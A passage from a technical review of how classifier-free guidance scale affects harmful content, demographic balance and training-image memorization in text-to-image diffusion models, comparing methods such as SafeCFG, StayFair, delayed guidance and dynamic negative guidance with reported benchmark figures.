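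The prompts may also matter. A nudity prompt can mainly describe a naked body, in which case guidance pushes directly toward one. If a violence prompt mostly describes a battlefield or a horror character, many images can match it equally well with or without visible injuries, so the likelihood ratio for injuries is close to 1.

Friedrich and colleagues varied the training data instead of the guidance and found a related difference between categories. Nudity and sexual content responded most strongly to the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm showed no significant relationship to it. They propose that a model has to learn from examples what nudity looks like, whereas hate depends more on how a viewer interprets the scene. But violent output also grew, from 5.0 to 7.1 percent of all images, as the unsafe share of the training data rose from zero to 9.6 percent. Their explanation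 therefore doesn't account for the nearly flat violence curve in the guidance sweep.

### What a lower scale costs

Lowering w from 8.5 to 2.5, where FID is best, would improve FID from 14.16 to 9.31 and halve the NudeNet rate. Nearly a third of the images from the nudity prompts would still be flagged, though, and the violence rate would fall by only 2 points. Other quality measures would get worse. A predicted aesthetic score drops from 6.26 to 6.10, and the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier can recognize the images easily, drops from 41.4 to 37.1. Because FID also improves with variety, it can be best at a lower scale than a user who wants one striking picture would choose.

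At w = 1 the NudeNet rate is lowest, but FID is more than three times as high as at w = 2.5. *The Silent Assistant* shows that with ordinary random starts, low scales often produce failed images. The CLIP score in Pan and colleagues' sweep shows no sign of such failures and is slightly better at w = 1 (0.41) than at the higher scales (0.39).

Newer models may have a different best guidance scale. *CFG-Ctrl* (2026) reports that FLUX-dev with standard guidance performs best at a scale of 2, in that paper's numbering, and that quality falls quickly at higher scales.

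### How SafeCFG works

SafeCFG keeps the guidance rule but changes the prediction that it moves away from. In place of the empty prompt, the model receives an altered version of the user's own prompt, written here as $A(c)$:

$$\text{guided prediction}=\epsilon(c)+(w-1)\,\bigl(\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(A(c))\bigr)$$

Here $\epsilon(c)$ is the noise the model predicts for the prompt $c$. A small two-layer transformer produces $A(c)$ from the prompt's text vectors. Training updates only this transformer and leaves the diffusion model's weights unchanged.

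The training data consists of prompts and images labeled clean or harmful. For a clean prompt $c_c$ and a harmful prompt $c_f$, with ∅ for the empty prompt, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=\bigl\|\epsilon(A(c_c))-\epsilon(\varnothing)\bigr\|^2+\bigl\|\epsilon(A(c_f))-\bigl(2\,\epsilon(c_f)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\bigr)\bigr\|^2$$

The first term makes the altered prompt act like an empty one whenever the prompt is clean, so clean prompts get ordinary guidance. For a harmful prompt, the second term sets a target in the same direction from the unconditional prediction as the prompt's own prediction, but twice as far away. Guidance away from that target leads back toward the unconditional prediction and past it. If the transformer matches the target exactly, a harmful prompt gets ordinary guidance at a scale of 2 − *w*, which is −6.5 when the user sets *w* to 8.5.

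In the earlier toy example, the unconditional prediction was (0.7, 0.9) and the conditional prediction was (0.5, 1). For a harmful prompt, the target is (0.3, 1.1). At w = 5, SafeCFG returns (0.5, 1) + 4 × (0.2, −0.1) = (1.3, 0.6). The first number of the implied clean image is 0.4, compared with 1.6 under ordinary guidance and 0.85 with no prompt.

Pan and colleagues describe the reversal as adaptive, with a stronger push for more harmful prompts, but the loss doesn't require this. It sets the same target for every prompt labeled harmful, with no separate target for the prompt's harmless words. In the tilted distribution, the exponent on the prompt's likelihood becomes 2 − *w*. When *w* is greater than 2, the exponent is negative and favors images that fit the whole prompt badly, including its setting and style.

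### The reversed sweep

| *w* | NudeNet | Q16, violence | Q16, illegal acts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 39% | 29% | 30.34 |
| 2.5 | 11% | 31% | 24% | 9.41 |
| 4 | 6% | 24% | 17% | 9.88 |
| 5.5 | 7% | 20% | 12% | 11.72 |
| 7 | 5% | 19% | 11% | 13.30 |
| 8.5 | 4% | 14% | 10% | 14.60 |
| 10 | 4% | 12% | 9% | 15.66 |

The first row matches ordinary guidance because the altered prompt has no weight at w = 1. As the scale rises, all three rates fall, and FID stays within half a point of its value under ordinary guidance. At w = 8.5, the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion comes close on nudity, at 6 percent, but its FID is 21.03.

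The transformer seems to fall well short of its target. At w = 2.5, a perfectly trained transformer would give harmful prompts a scale of −0.5, which should leave very little of the prompt in the picture, yet Q16 still flags 31 percent of the images for violence. A partial reversal may be preferable, since it could preserve more of the requested scene. Pan and colleagues show examples of harmful prompts but measure quality and prompt match only on clean ones, so their tables don't show how much of the scene survives.

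The method also worked on two later models at w = 8.5. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the NudeNet rate fell from 36 to 2 percent, the violence rate from 43 to 5 percent and the illegal-acts rate from 31 to 4 percent, while FID worsened from 16.81 to 18.38. On Stable Diffusion XL, the NudeNet rate fell from 41 to 1 percent, the violence rate from 38 to 9 percent and the illegal-acts rate from 31 to 9 percent, while FID worsened from 14.82 to 15.34.

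The unwanted side effects of removal are clearer with artistic styles. Pan and colleagues trained SafeCFG to remove the styles of Van Gogh and Picasso along with harmful content, while preserving those of 25 other artists. They measured how much each image changed using LPIPS, a learned metric of visual difference that is 0 for identical images. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, images from Van Gogh prompts changed by 0.525 and those from Picasso prompts by 0.497, more than with any of the four other methods tested. But images from prompts for the other artists also changed by 0.341, compared with 0.178 to 0.227 for the other methods. Pan and colleagues attribute this larger change to removing several concepts at once.

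Their test of how this disturbance grows with the guidance scale is hard to interpret. SafeCFG can't have any effect at w = 1, yet the other artists' pictures already differ from the reference images by 0.269 there. The reference images were probably generated at a different scale, in which case erasure didn't cause some of the measured change.

### Labels, test prompts and replication

SafeCFG needs someone to decide in advance which prompts are harmful. Pan and colleagues also use the trained transformer to fine-tune a diffusion model on unlabeled data, treating a prompt as harmful if its altered version lies far from the empty prompt. The transformer learned this distinction from labels, although they call the fine-tuning unsupervised. The fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a NudeNet rate of 9 percent, a violence rate of 32 percent and an FID of 19.16, all worse than SafeCFG's.

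Some of the harmful training prompts came from I2P, which is also the test set, and Pan and colleagues don't describe holding any prompts back for testing. Some of the measured safety may therefore come from training on the test prompts. A fairer test would use prompts from another source, including ones written to get around the transformer.

NudeNet and Q16 are standard tools, but Pan and colleagues do not report checking them for errors on these images. Such errors probably affect the measured rates more than the direction of the change. Friedrich and colleagues scored their images with four safety classifiers whose rates differed by a factor of about two, and all four ranked the models trained on the full dataset in the same order. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports a correlation of 0.943 between the violence scores of Q16 and GPT-4o,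 a general-purpose model, across different models and settings. A drop from 61 to 4 percent is too large to dismiss as detector error, though it could still include images that no longer show a person.

No independent group appears to have published a comparable sweep of explicit or violent content on either Stable Diffusion 1.4 or a model from 2025 or 2026. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* runs its models only at their default guidance scales, and *CFG-Ctrl* varies the scale but measures only quality. Results from Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not carry over to newer models. Friedrich and colleagues ran the same prompts on 17 openly available models released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the share of unsafe images rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Nudity stayed flat while hate and self-harm rose most steeply, so a sweep on a current model should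 also cover hate and self-harm.

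## Correcting the effect on group balance and copied training images

The guidance scale also affects whether a model produces near-copies of training images and whether it shows a lopsided mix of people. Detectors such as NudeNet don't measure either problem. Testers find near-copies by comparing each image with the training data, and they measure the mix of people by counting who appears in many images for the same prompt. The main remedies for both problems change only the guidance rule and leave the model's weights alone.

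### Model bias and guidance bias

A developer who balances the men and women in a model's pictures of doctors usually does so at one guidance scale, but users can choose another. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, split the resulting bias into two parts. Let $Q_w$ be the share of a group, such as women, among the images for a prompt at scale *w*, and let $T$ be the target share. Then

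$$Q_w-T=\underbrace{(Q_w-Q_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{guidance bias}}+\underbrace{(Q_{\text{ref}}-T)}_{\text{model bias}}$$

Model bias is the distance between a model's output and the target at a reference guidance scale. Guidance bias is the further change in output when a user moves away from that scale. For an ordinary model, the reference scale is w = 1, where guidance adds nothing. For a debiased model, it is the scale the developer used for the debiasing.

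Suppose the target is 50 percent women, and the model generates 40 percent at w = 1 and 25 percent at w = 7.5. The model bias is −10 percentage points, the guidance bias at 7.5 is −15, and the total is −25. The two biases can also cancel. If a model generates 60 percent women at w = 1 and 50 percent at w = 7.5, its biases are +10 and −10, so it looks fair when tested only at 7.5.

### When group ratios stay constant

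In the tilted distribution, a group's share changes with the scale when the prompt's likelihood differs between groups. For groups *a* and *b*,

$$\frac{p_w(a)}{p_w(b)}=\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}\cdot\frac{\text{average of } f^{\,w} \text{ over group } a}{\text{average of } f^{\,w} \text{ over group } b}$$

where $f$ is the likelihood of the prompt that guidance uses, and $p_0$ refers to images at w = 0. Kim and colleagues prove that the ratio is the same at every scale if $f$ has the same distribution within each group, a condition known as strong demographic parity.

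The condition requires more than equal averages of $f$, because the few pictures with the highest likelihood dominate a group's average at high scales. If $f$ is the true likelihood, the ratios can stay constant from w = 0 upward only if the prompt "nurse" produces the same share of women as an empty prompt. Few occupations are likely to meet that requirement, so the remedy has to change $f$ itself. The proof covers only the tilted distribution, which real samplers do not reproduce exactly. Kim and colleagues extend it to a sampler's actual output only for Gaussian data and a simple form of guidance, and they treat the condition as approximate for real networks.

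A correction can be tested fairly directly in classifier guidance, the older method that uses a separate classifier. Kim and colleagues trained the classifier with a penalty for distributing its outputs differently for men and women. They generated small celebrity portraits at eight guidance scales from 0 to 13. With an ordinary classifier, the share of women varied across these scales by 20.6 percentage points for "smiling" and 39.2 points for "blond hair". The penalty reduced this variation to 3.5 and 12.4 points. Two standard debiasing methods, which don't match the whole distribution, left 11 to 12 points for "smiling" and 29 to 33 points for "blond hair".

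### Shifting the empty prompt

Classifier-free guidance has no separate classifier to retrain. The method of Kim and colleagues, StayFair, changes the unconditional branch instead, as SafeCFG does for safety. It moves the embedding of the empty prompt (the vectors from the text encoder) along an attribute direction:

$$E(\varnothing_y)=E(\varnothing)+\alpha\,\frac{E(a^+)-E(a^-)}{\lVert E(a^+)-E(a^-)\rVert}$$

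Here $a^+$ and $a^-$ are opposite descriptions such as "male" and "female", and α sets the direction and size of the shift for the prompt $y$. Guidance steers the image away from whatever the unconditional branch contains. If a higher scale adds men to pictures of engineers, shifting the empty prompt toward "male" weakens that effect. Kim and colleagues observed that group ratios change least when the real prompt and the shifted empty prompt produce a similar mix of people. The rest of the empty prompt is unchanged, so guidance still strengthens the occupation.

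Each prompt needs its own α. In the full version of StayFair, the operator generates images with several values of α at the lowest, middle and highest scales, then refines the search around the value that gives the flattest curve. This works because the slope of the curve changes steadily with α. In a version that needs less computation, the operator generates five images at the lowest scale and five at the highest, counts the women in each set, and looks up α in a table compiled from earlier searches.

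### The test on 33 occupations

Kim and colleagues used the prompt "A photo of the face of a/an [occupation]" for 33 occupations. They generated 100 images per prompt with each of three seeds at five evenly spaced guidance scales. A CLIP classifier labeled each person as male or female, and the researchers discarded images with uncertain labels. The table gives the worst bias, the largest distance from 50 percent women at any of the five scales, averaged over the occupations.

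| Model | Scales | Worst bias, ordinary guidance | Worst bias, StayFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.5 to 12.5 | 32.5 points | 30.8 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.5 to 7.5 | 43.0 points | 36.6 points |
| FLUX.2 (klein 9B Base) | 1 to 5 | 44.3 points | 36.0 points |

On FLUX.2, the gap between the highest and lowest share of women fell from 15.9 to 8.4 points, and the average bias fell by 6.7 points. The CLIP score and two measures of image quality barely changed on any model. StayFair limits the drift but doesn't correct the model bias, and large imbalances remain. A worst bias of 36 points corresponds to 14 or 86 percent women.

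Some of the remaining range is probably due to chance. Kim and colleagues appear to have scored each run of 100 images separately, since they report standard deviations over seeds. If the true share is 20 percent at every scale, a count from 100 images has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and the highest and lowest of five independent counts would differ by about 9 points on average. Shared seeds, as in a guidance sweep, reduce this difference. An operator still needs many more than 100 images per scale to show that a ratio is constant to within a few points.

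A side experiment with colored digits likely explains the smaller gain on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each digit stood for an occupation and its color for gender, and 20 to 80 percent of each digit's images were red. At w = 1, the generated shares differed from those in the training data by about 2 percentage points. About two-thirds of the change as guidance increased occurred between the two lowest scales tested. The sweep on Stable Diffusion 1.5 started at 2.5, so it missed most of the range where the ratios change fastest. The nudity rate in Pan and colleagues' sweep also rose most steeply at low scales.

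The colored-digit experiment also confirms that guidance doesn't always favor the majority. When Kim and colleagues guided the same diffusion model with a classifier trained on reversed colors, the ratios moved in the opposite direction.

In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, a higher guidance scale can reduce the share of women even when they are the majority. Kim and colleagues compared the lowest and highest scales for 100 combinations of occupation and prompt wording. On their fitted curves, a higher scale increases the share of women only if they already make up more than about 61 percent of the images on Stable Diffusion 3, or 63 percent on FLUX.2. An occupation with 55 percent women at a low scale therefore tends to have a smaller share of women at a high one. On FLUX.2, guidance strengthened the real-world majority in 96.2 percent of the cases with a male-majority occupation, but in only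 39.6 percent of those with a female majority.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to an unconditional branch that leans female, which makes guidance push toward men. They infer the lean from the curves. In a second test that supports it, shifting the empty prompt toward "male" moved the dividing lines to 52 and 50 percent. They suggest the lean could come from attempts to rebalance the training data. Neither model's data is public, but if they are right, an attempt to add women may have led to more men at the guidance scales people use.

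Race is harder to correct because it has more than two groups. With four groups on Stable Diffusion 3, StayFair reduced the range from 20.2 to 16.0 points. Sometimes the majority grew, sometimes a minority, and sometimes two groups together, so a single attribute direction may not capture every change.

### Why a debiased model drifts

A model adjusted to be balanced at one guidance scale still has guidance bias at the others, because the share of each group still changes with the scale. Suppose a developer has adjusted a model so that 50 percent of its images show men at w = 7.5, and each additional unit of guidance multiplies the odds of a man by 1.2. At w = 12.5 the odds are 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, so 71 percent of the images show men. At w = 2.5 only 29 percent do.

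Kim and colleagues found such drift in two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that existing methods had debiased at w = 7.5. One method fine-tunes the model (FT), and the other, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), edits its cross-attention layers. They also tried extending each method to all five scales, either by drawing a random scale at each training step or by making a separate model for each scale. The table shows the range of the share of women, in percentage points.

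| Debiasing method | Debiased at 7.5 only | Random scales | Separate model per scale | Debiased at 7.5, with StayFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 13.2 | 13.7 | 30.6 | 7.6 |
| FT | 19.3 | 12.0 | 17.9 | 9.4 |

Separate models did poorly because each had its own leftover bias, so the ratio jumped between scales. For UCE, the edit failed altogether at two of the five scales. Random scales helped FT but raised its average bias from 14.1 to 16.5 points. StayFair left FT's average bias almost unchanged at 13.8 points, so the gain was in stability.

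An operator who can fix the guidance scale doesn't need StayFair and can debias the model at that scale. StayFair is more useful when users control the scale and the prompts are known in advance, as in a tool that illustrates job advertisements. The search for α happens before deployment, and its first pass takes 1,500 images per prompt if it tests five values with 100 images each at three scales. After that, an ordinary model needs no more computation per image than usual. A debiased model needs at least one additional network evaluation per step, because the formula combines the usual empty prompt with the shifted one.

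For prompts that nobody has searched in advance, the lookup version needs ten trial images. On Stable Diffusion 3, it reduced the range from 9.9 to 8.6 points, while the full search reduced it to 7.8. Five images are a small sample, and Kim and colleagues warn that a wrong α can make the imbalance worse.

### Caption mismatch and apparent amplification

Comparing generated images with training data can overstate how much a model amplifies bias. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) examined 62 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using four prompts and 500 images per prompt. The study defined amplification as how far the share of women is from 50 percent in the generated images, minus the same distance in the training images. If 25 percent of the training pictures of engineers show women but 10 percent of the generated ones do, the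 amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points.

Average amplification was 12.57 points when the comparison used training images whose captions simply mentioned the occupation. But those captions differ from the test prompts, because more than half of them state a gender, and they do so more often when the person's gender is unusual for the job. For female mechanics, 68 percent of the captions mention gender, compared with 30 percent for male mechanics. A prompt for "a mechanic" is more like the captions that leave gender out, and the images with those captions contain fewer women.

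Seshadri and colleagues reduced the mismatch in several ways:

| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 points |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 points |

The last row is a lower bound because some captions already specify the person's gender, as in "female mechanic". Using only the captions that don't state a gender as prompts gave 2.05 points.

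These results don't conflict with StayFair's. Seshadri and colleagues compared a model's output with its training data at one fixed guidance scale. Guidance bias is the difference between the same model's outputs for the same prompt at two scales, so a mismatch between captions and prompts can't produce it. Some of the 4.35 points that remain after both restrictions may be guidance bias. The low figure for full captions could mean that guidance has little effect on who appears when prompts are detailed, although shifts in opposite directions might also cancel in the average.

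An operator who finds few women among the generated engineers should therefore run the same prompt at w = 1, with the other sampler settings unchanged, before blaming the guidance or the data. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) shows that sampler settings alone can raise or lower bias when the trained model is fixed. The settings it studies include the number of steps, the amount of fresh noise and the guidance scale.

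### How guidance leads to a copied image

A diffusion model sometimes reproduces a training image almost exactly, or copies its layout with small changes. This memorization can infringe copyright or expose private pictures. Researchers usually measure it with the SSCD score, which uses a network trained to detect copies to compare a generated image with training images. A score above 0.5 suggests a copy.

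For a memorized prompt, guided sampling produces nearly the same image from almost any starting noise. Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization*, attribute this to an attraction basin, the set of noisy images and sampling steps from which guided sampling very probably ends close to the memorized image. They describe the basin as a funnel that starts wide and narrows as the noise decreases.

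To find the edge of the basin, they began sampling at w = 0, without influence from the prompt, and turned guidance on at different steps. Step indices run from about 1,000 for pure noise down to 0. For one prompt about a radio show, turning guidance on at index 779 or earlier in sampling produced the memorized picture, but waiting one more step, until 759, produced a new one. They call this change the transition point.

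The sampler can detect the transition from the conditional and unconditional predictions it already computes. For a memorized prompt, the difference between them is unusually large at first, then drops sharply around the transition point. For other prompts, it stays low and nearly flat. If guidance is on from the start, the difference for a memorized prompt stays high throughout, which is consistent with the sample never leaving the basin. This evidence comes from observed sampling runs and does not prove that every copied image has such a basin.

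### Delayed and opposite guidance

Delayed guidance keeps *w* at 0 until the transition point and then uses the normal scale. In some fine-tuned models, the transition comes at the same step for every prompt, so the operator can set that step once. In the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, the step depends on both the prompt and the starting noise, so the sampler tracks the squared difference between the two predictions and turns guidance on after its first local minimum.

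If the transition comes late, few guided steps remain and the image may fit the prompt poorly. Opposite guidance starts with a negative scale, such as −7.5, which is meant to make the image leave the basin sooner, and switches to the usual 7.5 after the transition. In the toy example from the first section, a scale of −5 gives (0.7, 0.9) − 5 × (−0.2, 0.1) = (1.7, 0.4). The first number of the implied clean image is then 0.1, compared with 0.85 at w = 0 and 1.6 at w = 5.

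Jain and colleagues tested both methods on three models with different causes of memorization. The first was Stable Diffusion 2.1 fine-tuned on only 10,000 images. The second was version 1.4 fine-tuned on 200 prompts repeated 200 times each, along with 120,000 unrepeated prompts. The third was the original version 1.4, tested on 500 prompts it is known to have memorized.

| Model | Guidance | SSCD, 95th percentile | SSCD, mean | CLIP score | FID |
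|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dataset | Ordinary | 0.65 | not given | 0.303 | 16.8 |
| | Delayed | 0.29 | not given | 0.298 | 19.8 |
| | Opposite, then ordinary | 0.38 | not given | 0.302 | 15.7 |
| Repeated images | Ordinary | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.311 | 106.5 |
| | Delayed | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.302 | 138.9 |
| | Opposite, then ordinary | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.291 | 140.1 |
| Original 1.4 | Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.314 | 155.4 |
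| | Delayed | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.290 | 169.7 |
| | Opposite, then ordinary | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.287 | 155.4 |

Delayed guidance works best on the model fine-tuned on a small dataset, where it brings even the 95th percentile well below 0.5. For the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, the mean falls by about half, but the 95th percentile stays at 0.87, so at least one image in twenty is still probably a near-copy. This may be because a small early dip in the difference counts as the first local minimum and turns guidance on inside the basin. An earlier method that reduces the model's attention to "trigger" words did better on these prompts, with a 95th percentile of 0.67, a mean of 0.25 and a CLIP score of 0.311. It barely helped the fine-tuned model, where the 95th percentile fell only to 0.60.

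The rise in FID for the model with repeated images is hard to interpret, because FID rose almost in step with the fall in copying across all the methods tested on that model. Exact copies may match the reference photographs especially well, in which case removing them worsens FID even if the new images look just as good. The lower CLIP scores are a clearer sign of a drawback. At w = 0, the early steps settle much of the layout without using the prompt, and the later steps have to fit the prompt to that layout.

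The timing of guidance also matters for a model fine-tuned on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Starting guidance at index 700 lowered the 95th percentile of similarity from 0.37 to 0.30 and improved FID from 43.4 to 38.9. Starting at 600 lowered similarity further, to 0.28, but worsened FID to 45.7.

### Detection and cost

Delayed guidance adds almost no computation. On one A100 graphics processor, Jain and colleagues measured an average of 1.26 seconds per image for both ordinary sampling and delayed guidance. The attention method took 2.08 seconds, and a method that optimizes the prompt's embedding took 2.86 seconds.

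The operator first has to know which prompts are memorized, however, because other prompts have no transition point. Sampling every prompt once with ordinary guidance would roughly double the time. A faster test measures the difference between the two predictions at the first step and treats the prompt as memorized if that difference exceeds a threshold. A missed prompt can still produce a copied training image, while a false alarm delays guidance for no benefit and may weaken the image's match with the prompt. Operators should therefore test the threshold on ordinary prompts as well as memorized ones.

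Unlike StayFair's search, this check can run on a new prompt, so it suits a public service with open-ended requests. It also works with class labels, since it doesn't need to edit text.

Several methods from 2026 try to avoid weakening the whole prompt's effect. In *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up each cross-attention layer. For memorized prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a few heads in the first four layers responded unusually strongly to the prompt. Weakening the three strongest heads in a layer clearly reduced copying, while weakening the three weakest had almost no effect. Their method removes only part of the prompt's effect in the strongest heads, and they report that it balances copying and image quality better than earlier methods.

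Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, steer sampling away from the original training image and toward a different image that still fits the prompt. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) instead replaces the padding tokens that fill out a short prompt and masks the vector that marks the end of the text. This keeps runtime close to that of ordinary sampling, so it suits operators who mainly care about speed.

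### Memorization without copying

A model can treat its training images differently from new ones even if it never copies them. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, call this structural memorization. They add the same amount of noise to training images and to unseen validation images, let the model reconstruct both sets, and compute the relative generalization gap:

$$G=\frac{\text{validation error}-\text{training error}}{\text{training error}}$$

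A gap of 0.1 means the error is 10 percent larger on unseen images. In their experiments, the gap grew with longer training and larger models, and was widest at intermediate noise levels. It also grew when they retrained a model on the same images with more and finer classes, especially at higher noise levels. They regard text prompts as an extreme case of such fine conditions.

They then applied guidance to a model that generates small ImageNet images from class labels. As the guidance scale w rose from 1, the gap widened, then narrowed at moderate to high scales. Image quality was best at about w = 1.9.

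The narrowing doesn't mean that strong guidance prevents copying. Kaiser and Kollmann attribute it to overcorrection, in which guidance exaggerates small differences between the two predictions and makes the results worse overall. They don't count copied images in this test, and they leave open how treating training and unseen images differently relates to copying. Jain and colleagues found near-copies in Stable Diffusion at ordinary guidance scales. Raising the scale to avoid memorization would therefore be a mistake, and an operator who lowers it should check the result with a copy detector.

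## Steering away from an unwanted concept during sampling

An operator who can't retrain a model can still steer the sampler away from a concept by describing it. In negative guidance, the sampler subtracts the direction of the unwanted concept from the model's prediction at each step. SafeCFG has to learn its reversal from labeled prompts, but most of the methods below need only a short text describing the concept. They differ mainly in how strongly they subtract, at which steps, and in which parts of the image.

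### Negative prompting

Stable Diffusion's text encoder handles negation badly. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, give the example of a gentleman from the 1800s "without a mustache", who almost always comes out with one. Users therefore put "a mustache" in a separate field, the negative prompt. With $c$ for the main prompt, $n$ for the negative prompt and ∅ for the empty one, the rule is

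$$\text{guided prediction}=\epsilon(\varnothing)+w\,\bigl(\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\bigr)-\lambda\,\bigl(\epsilon(n)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\bigr)$$

In negative prompting, the weight λ is the same at every step. A common shortcut replaces the empty prompt in the ordinary guidance rule with the negative prompt, which is equivalent to setting λ to *w* − 1. The shortcut needs two network evaluations per step instead of three, so the full rule takes about 50% longer. Models distilled to run in a few steps often use no guidance, and without guidance a negative prompt has no effect.

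In terms of the tilted distribution, the rule divides the probability of each image by the likelihood of the negative prompt raised to the power λ:

$$p(x)\,\frac{p(c\mid x)^{w}}{p(n\mid x)^{\lambda}}$$

This division skews results even for harmless prompts. Suppose two portraits fit the prompt equally well and neither shows nudity, but the likelihood of the negative prompt "nudity" is 0.01 for a person in a T-shirt and 0.001 for a person in a winter coat. With λ = 7.5, the rule weights the coat portrait more heavily by a factor of 10^7.5, or about 32 million.

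The same weight can be too small for an adversarial prompt. Suppose the prompt's likelihood is ten times as high for an explicit picture as for a harmless one, and the negative prompt's likelihood is nine times as high. If the two pictures are otherwise equally common and both *w* and λ are 7.5, the explicit picture is still (10/9)^7.5, or about 2.2, times as likely as the harmless one.

Chang, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models*, measured both problems on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On P4D, a published collection of hostile test prompts, a fixed weight of 7.5 reduced the attack success rate (the share of prompts that still produce the forbidden content) from 96.0 to 29.8 percent, and a weight of 20 reduced it to zero. On harmless COCO captions, however, raising the weight from 7.5 to 20 lowered the CLIP score from 0.313 to 0.277 and raised FID from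 107 to 153. These FID values appear to measure the distance from the unmodified model's own pictures, and they come from only 100 captions, so the trend is more informative than the exact values.

In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that a negative prompt takes effect only after the main prompt has begun to produce the unwanted content. They describe removal as a cancellation between the two prompts, and early in sampling there is nothing to cancel. A negative prompt applied too early can even create the object it was meant to remove.

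### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski and colleagues brought negative guidance into safety work in 2022 with Safe Latent Diffusion. Their method uses a fixed text that lists unsafe concepts, but it doesn't subtract the unsafe direction everywhere or at every step. Three settings control it:

- **Threshold.** The method compares the prompt's prediction with the unsafe text's prediction at each position of the latent grid. It subtracts the unsafe direction only where the first minus the second is below the threshold, so a higher threshold makes it act in more places.
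- **Warm-up.** The method makes no correction during the first steps, which lets the main prompt settle the overall composition.
- **Momentum.** The method adds a running average of earlier corrections to the current one, so corrections that keep pointing the same way grow stronger. The average already builds up during the warm-up.

The strongest setting worked well on I2P's ordinary prompts but much worse on adversarial ones. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) report in *Concept Removal Guidance* that the setting lowered attack success on MMA-Diffusion's adversarial prompts only from 94.9 to 88.5 percent. Koulischer and colleagues criticize the weighting as a heuristic that does not explicitly account for how far sampling has progressed.

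### Weighting by the odds

Koulischer and colleagues derive a changing weight from a different target distribution. Negative prompting divides by the likelihood of the negative prompt, but what the user wants is the probability that the concept is absent. With $p$ for the probability that the noisy image $x$ belongs to the unwanted concept, that target is $p(x)(1-p)$. Its score contains the term

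$$\nabla\log(1-p)=-\frac{p}{1-p}\,\nabla\log p$$

The gradient of $\log p$ is the difference between the scores with and without the negative prompt. Dynamic Negative Guidance therefore keeps the direction of negative prompting and replaces the fixed weight with a constant times $p/(1-p)$, the odds that the concept is present. The odds are about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01, 1 when $p$ is 0.5, and 9 when $p$ is 0.9.

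For the two harmless portraits, the factor $1-p$ is 0.99 and 0.999. Raised to the power 7.5, these values still differ by only about 7 percent. The weight is also small at the start of sampling, when heavy noise keeps $p$ close to the initial estimate, so the method avoids most of the early subtraction that Ban and colleagues warn about.

The sampler estimates $p$ from the diffusion model's own predictions. At each step, the model predicts the slightly less noisy image twice, once with the negative prompt and once without. If the actual image is closer to the prediction made with the negative prompt, the sampler raises $p$, and otherwise it lowers $p$. $p$ can fall sharply but rises slowly, because a model conditioned only on cats can be badly wrong about a truck, while the unconditional model is never far wrong about a cat. To compensate, Koulischer and colleagues scale down the differences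 with a temperature setting, add a small upward bias, and keep $p$ within fixed limits.

They tested the method by removing one class at a time from models trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When the settings were strict enough to remove nearly all forbidden images, the method preserved quality and the balance of the other classes better than negative prompting or Safe Latent Diffusion on all four CIFAR-10 classes they report.

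There is much less evidence on text prompts. The group tested Stable Diffusion 2 on five prompts that imply an object without naming it, such as "English breakfast", which usually produces an egg. They ran each prompt with a related negative prompt ("an egg") and an unrelated one (a view of a skyline). With the unrelated prompt, the dynamic weight fell to zero and the picture barely changed, while negative prompting altered details such as a teacup. However, they measured only how much the pictures changed and did not measure whether the egg was gone.

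Choi and colleagues found the odds unreliable for nudity. When $p$ is close to 1, a small error such as 0.995 instead of 0.99 roughly doubles the weight, from 99 to 199. It also isn't clear what the model should compare the concept with. "Not a cat" is a clear alternative when a model knows ten classes, but "not nudity" covers almost every picture anyone could describe. In their tests, $p$ usually stayed too low for the method to have much effect.

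Choi and colleagues made the method take effect by raising the temperature above 1, although Koulischer and colleagues had proposed values below 1. On MMA-Diffusion, attack success fell from 72.8 percent at a temperature of 0.5 to 13.9 percent at 1.5, but some harmless pictures became blurred or oversaturated. Capping the weight at 50 reduced this damage but raised attack success to 39.1 percent. These figures come from Choi and colleagues' own version of the method, in which they changed one approximation because the original formula for text prompts had little effect in their experiments.

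### Concept Removal Guidance

Choi and colleagues replace the odds with a measure that doesn't need a definition of "everything else". Their method, Concept Removal Guidance, estimates how strongly the unwanted concept is present and makes the smallest change that lowers the estimate to a chosen limit.

They define the presence of concept $n$ under prompt $c$ as the average of $\log p(n\mid x)$ over the images that the prompt produces. By Bayes' rule,

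$$\log p(n\mid x)=\log p(n)+\log p(x\mid n)-\log p(x)$$

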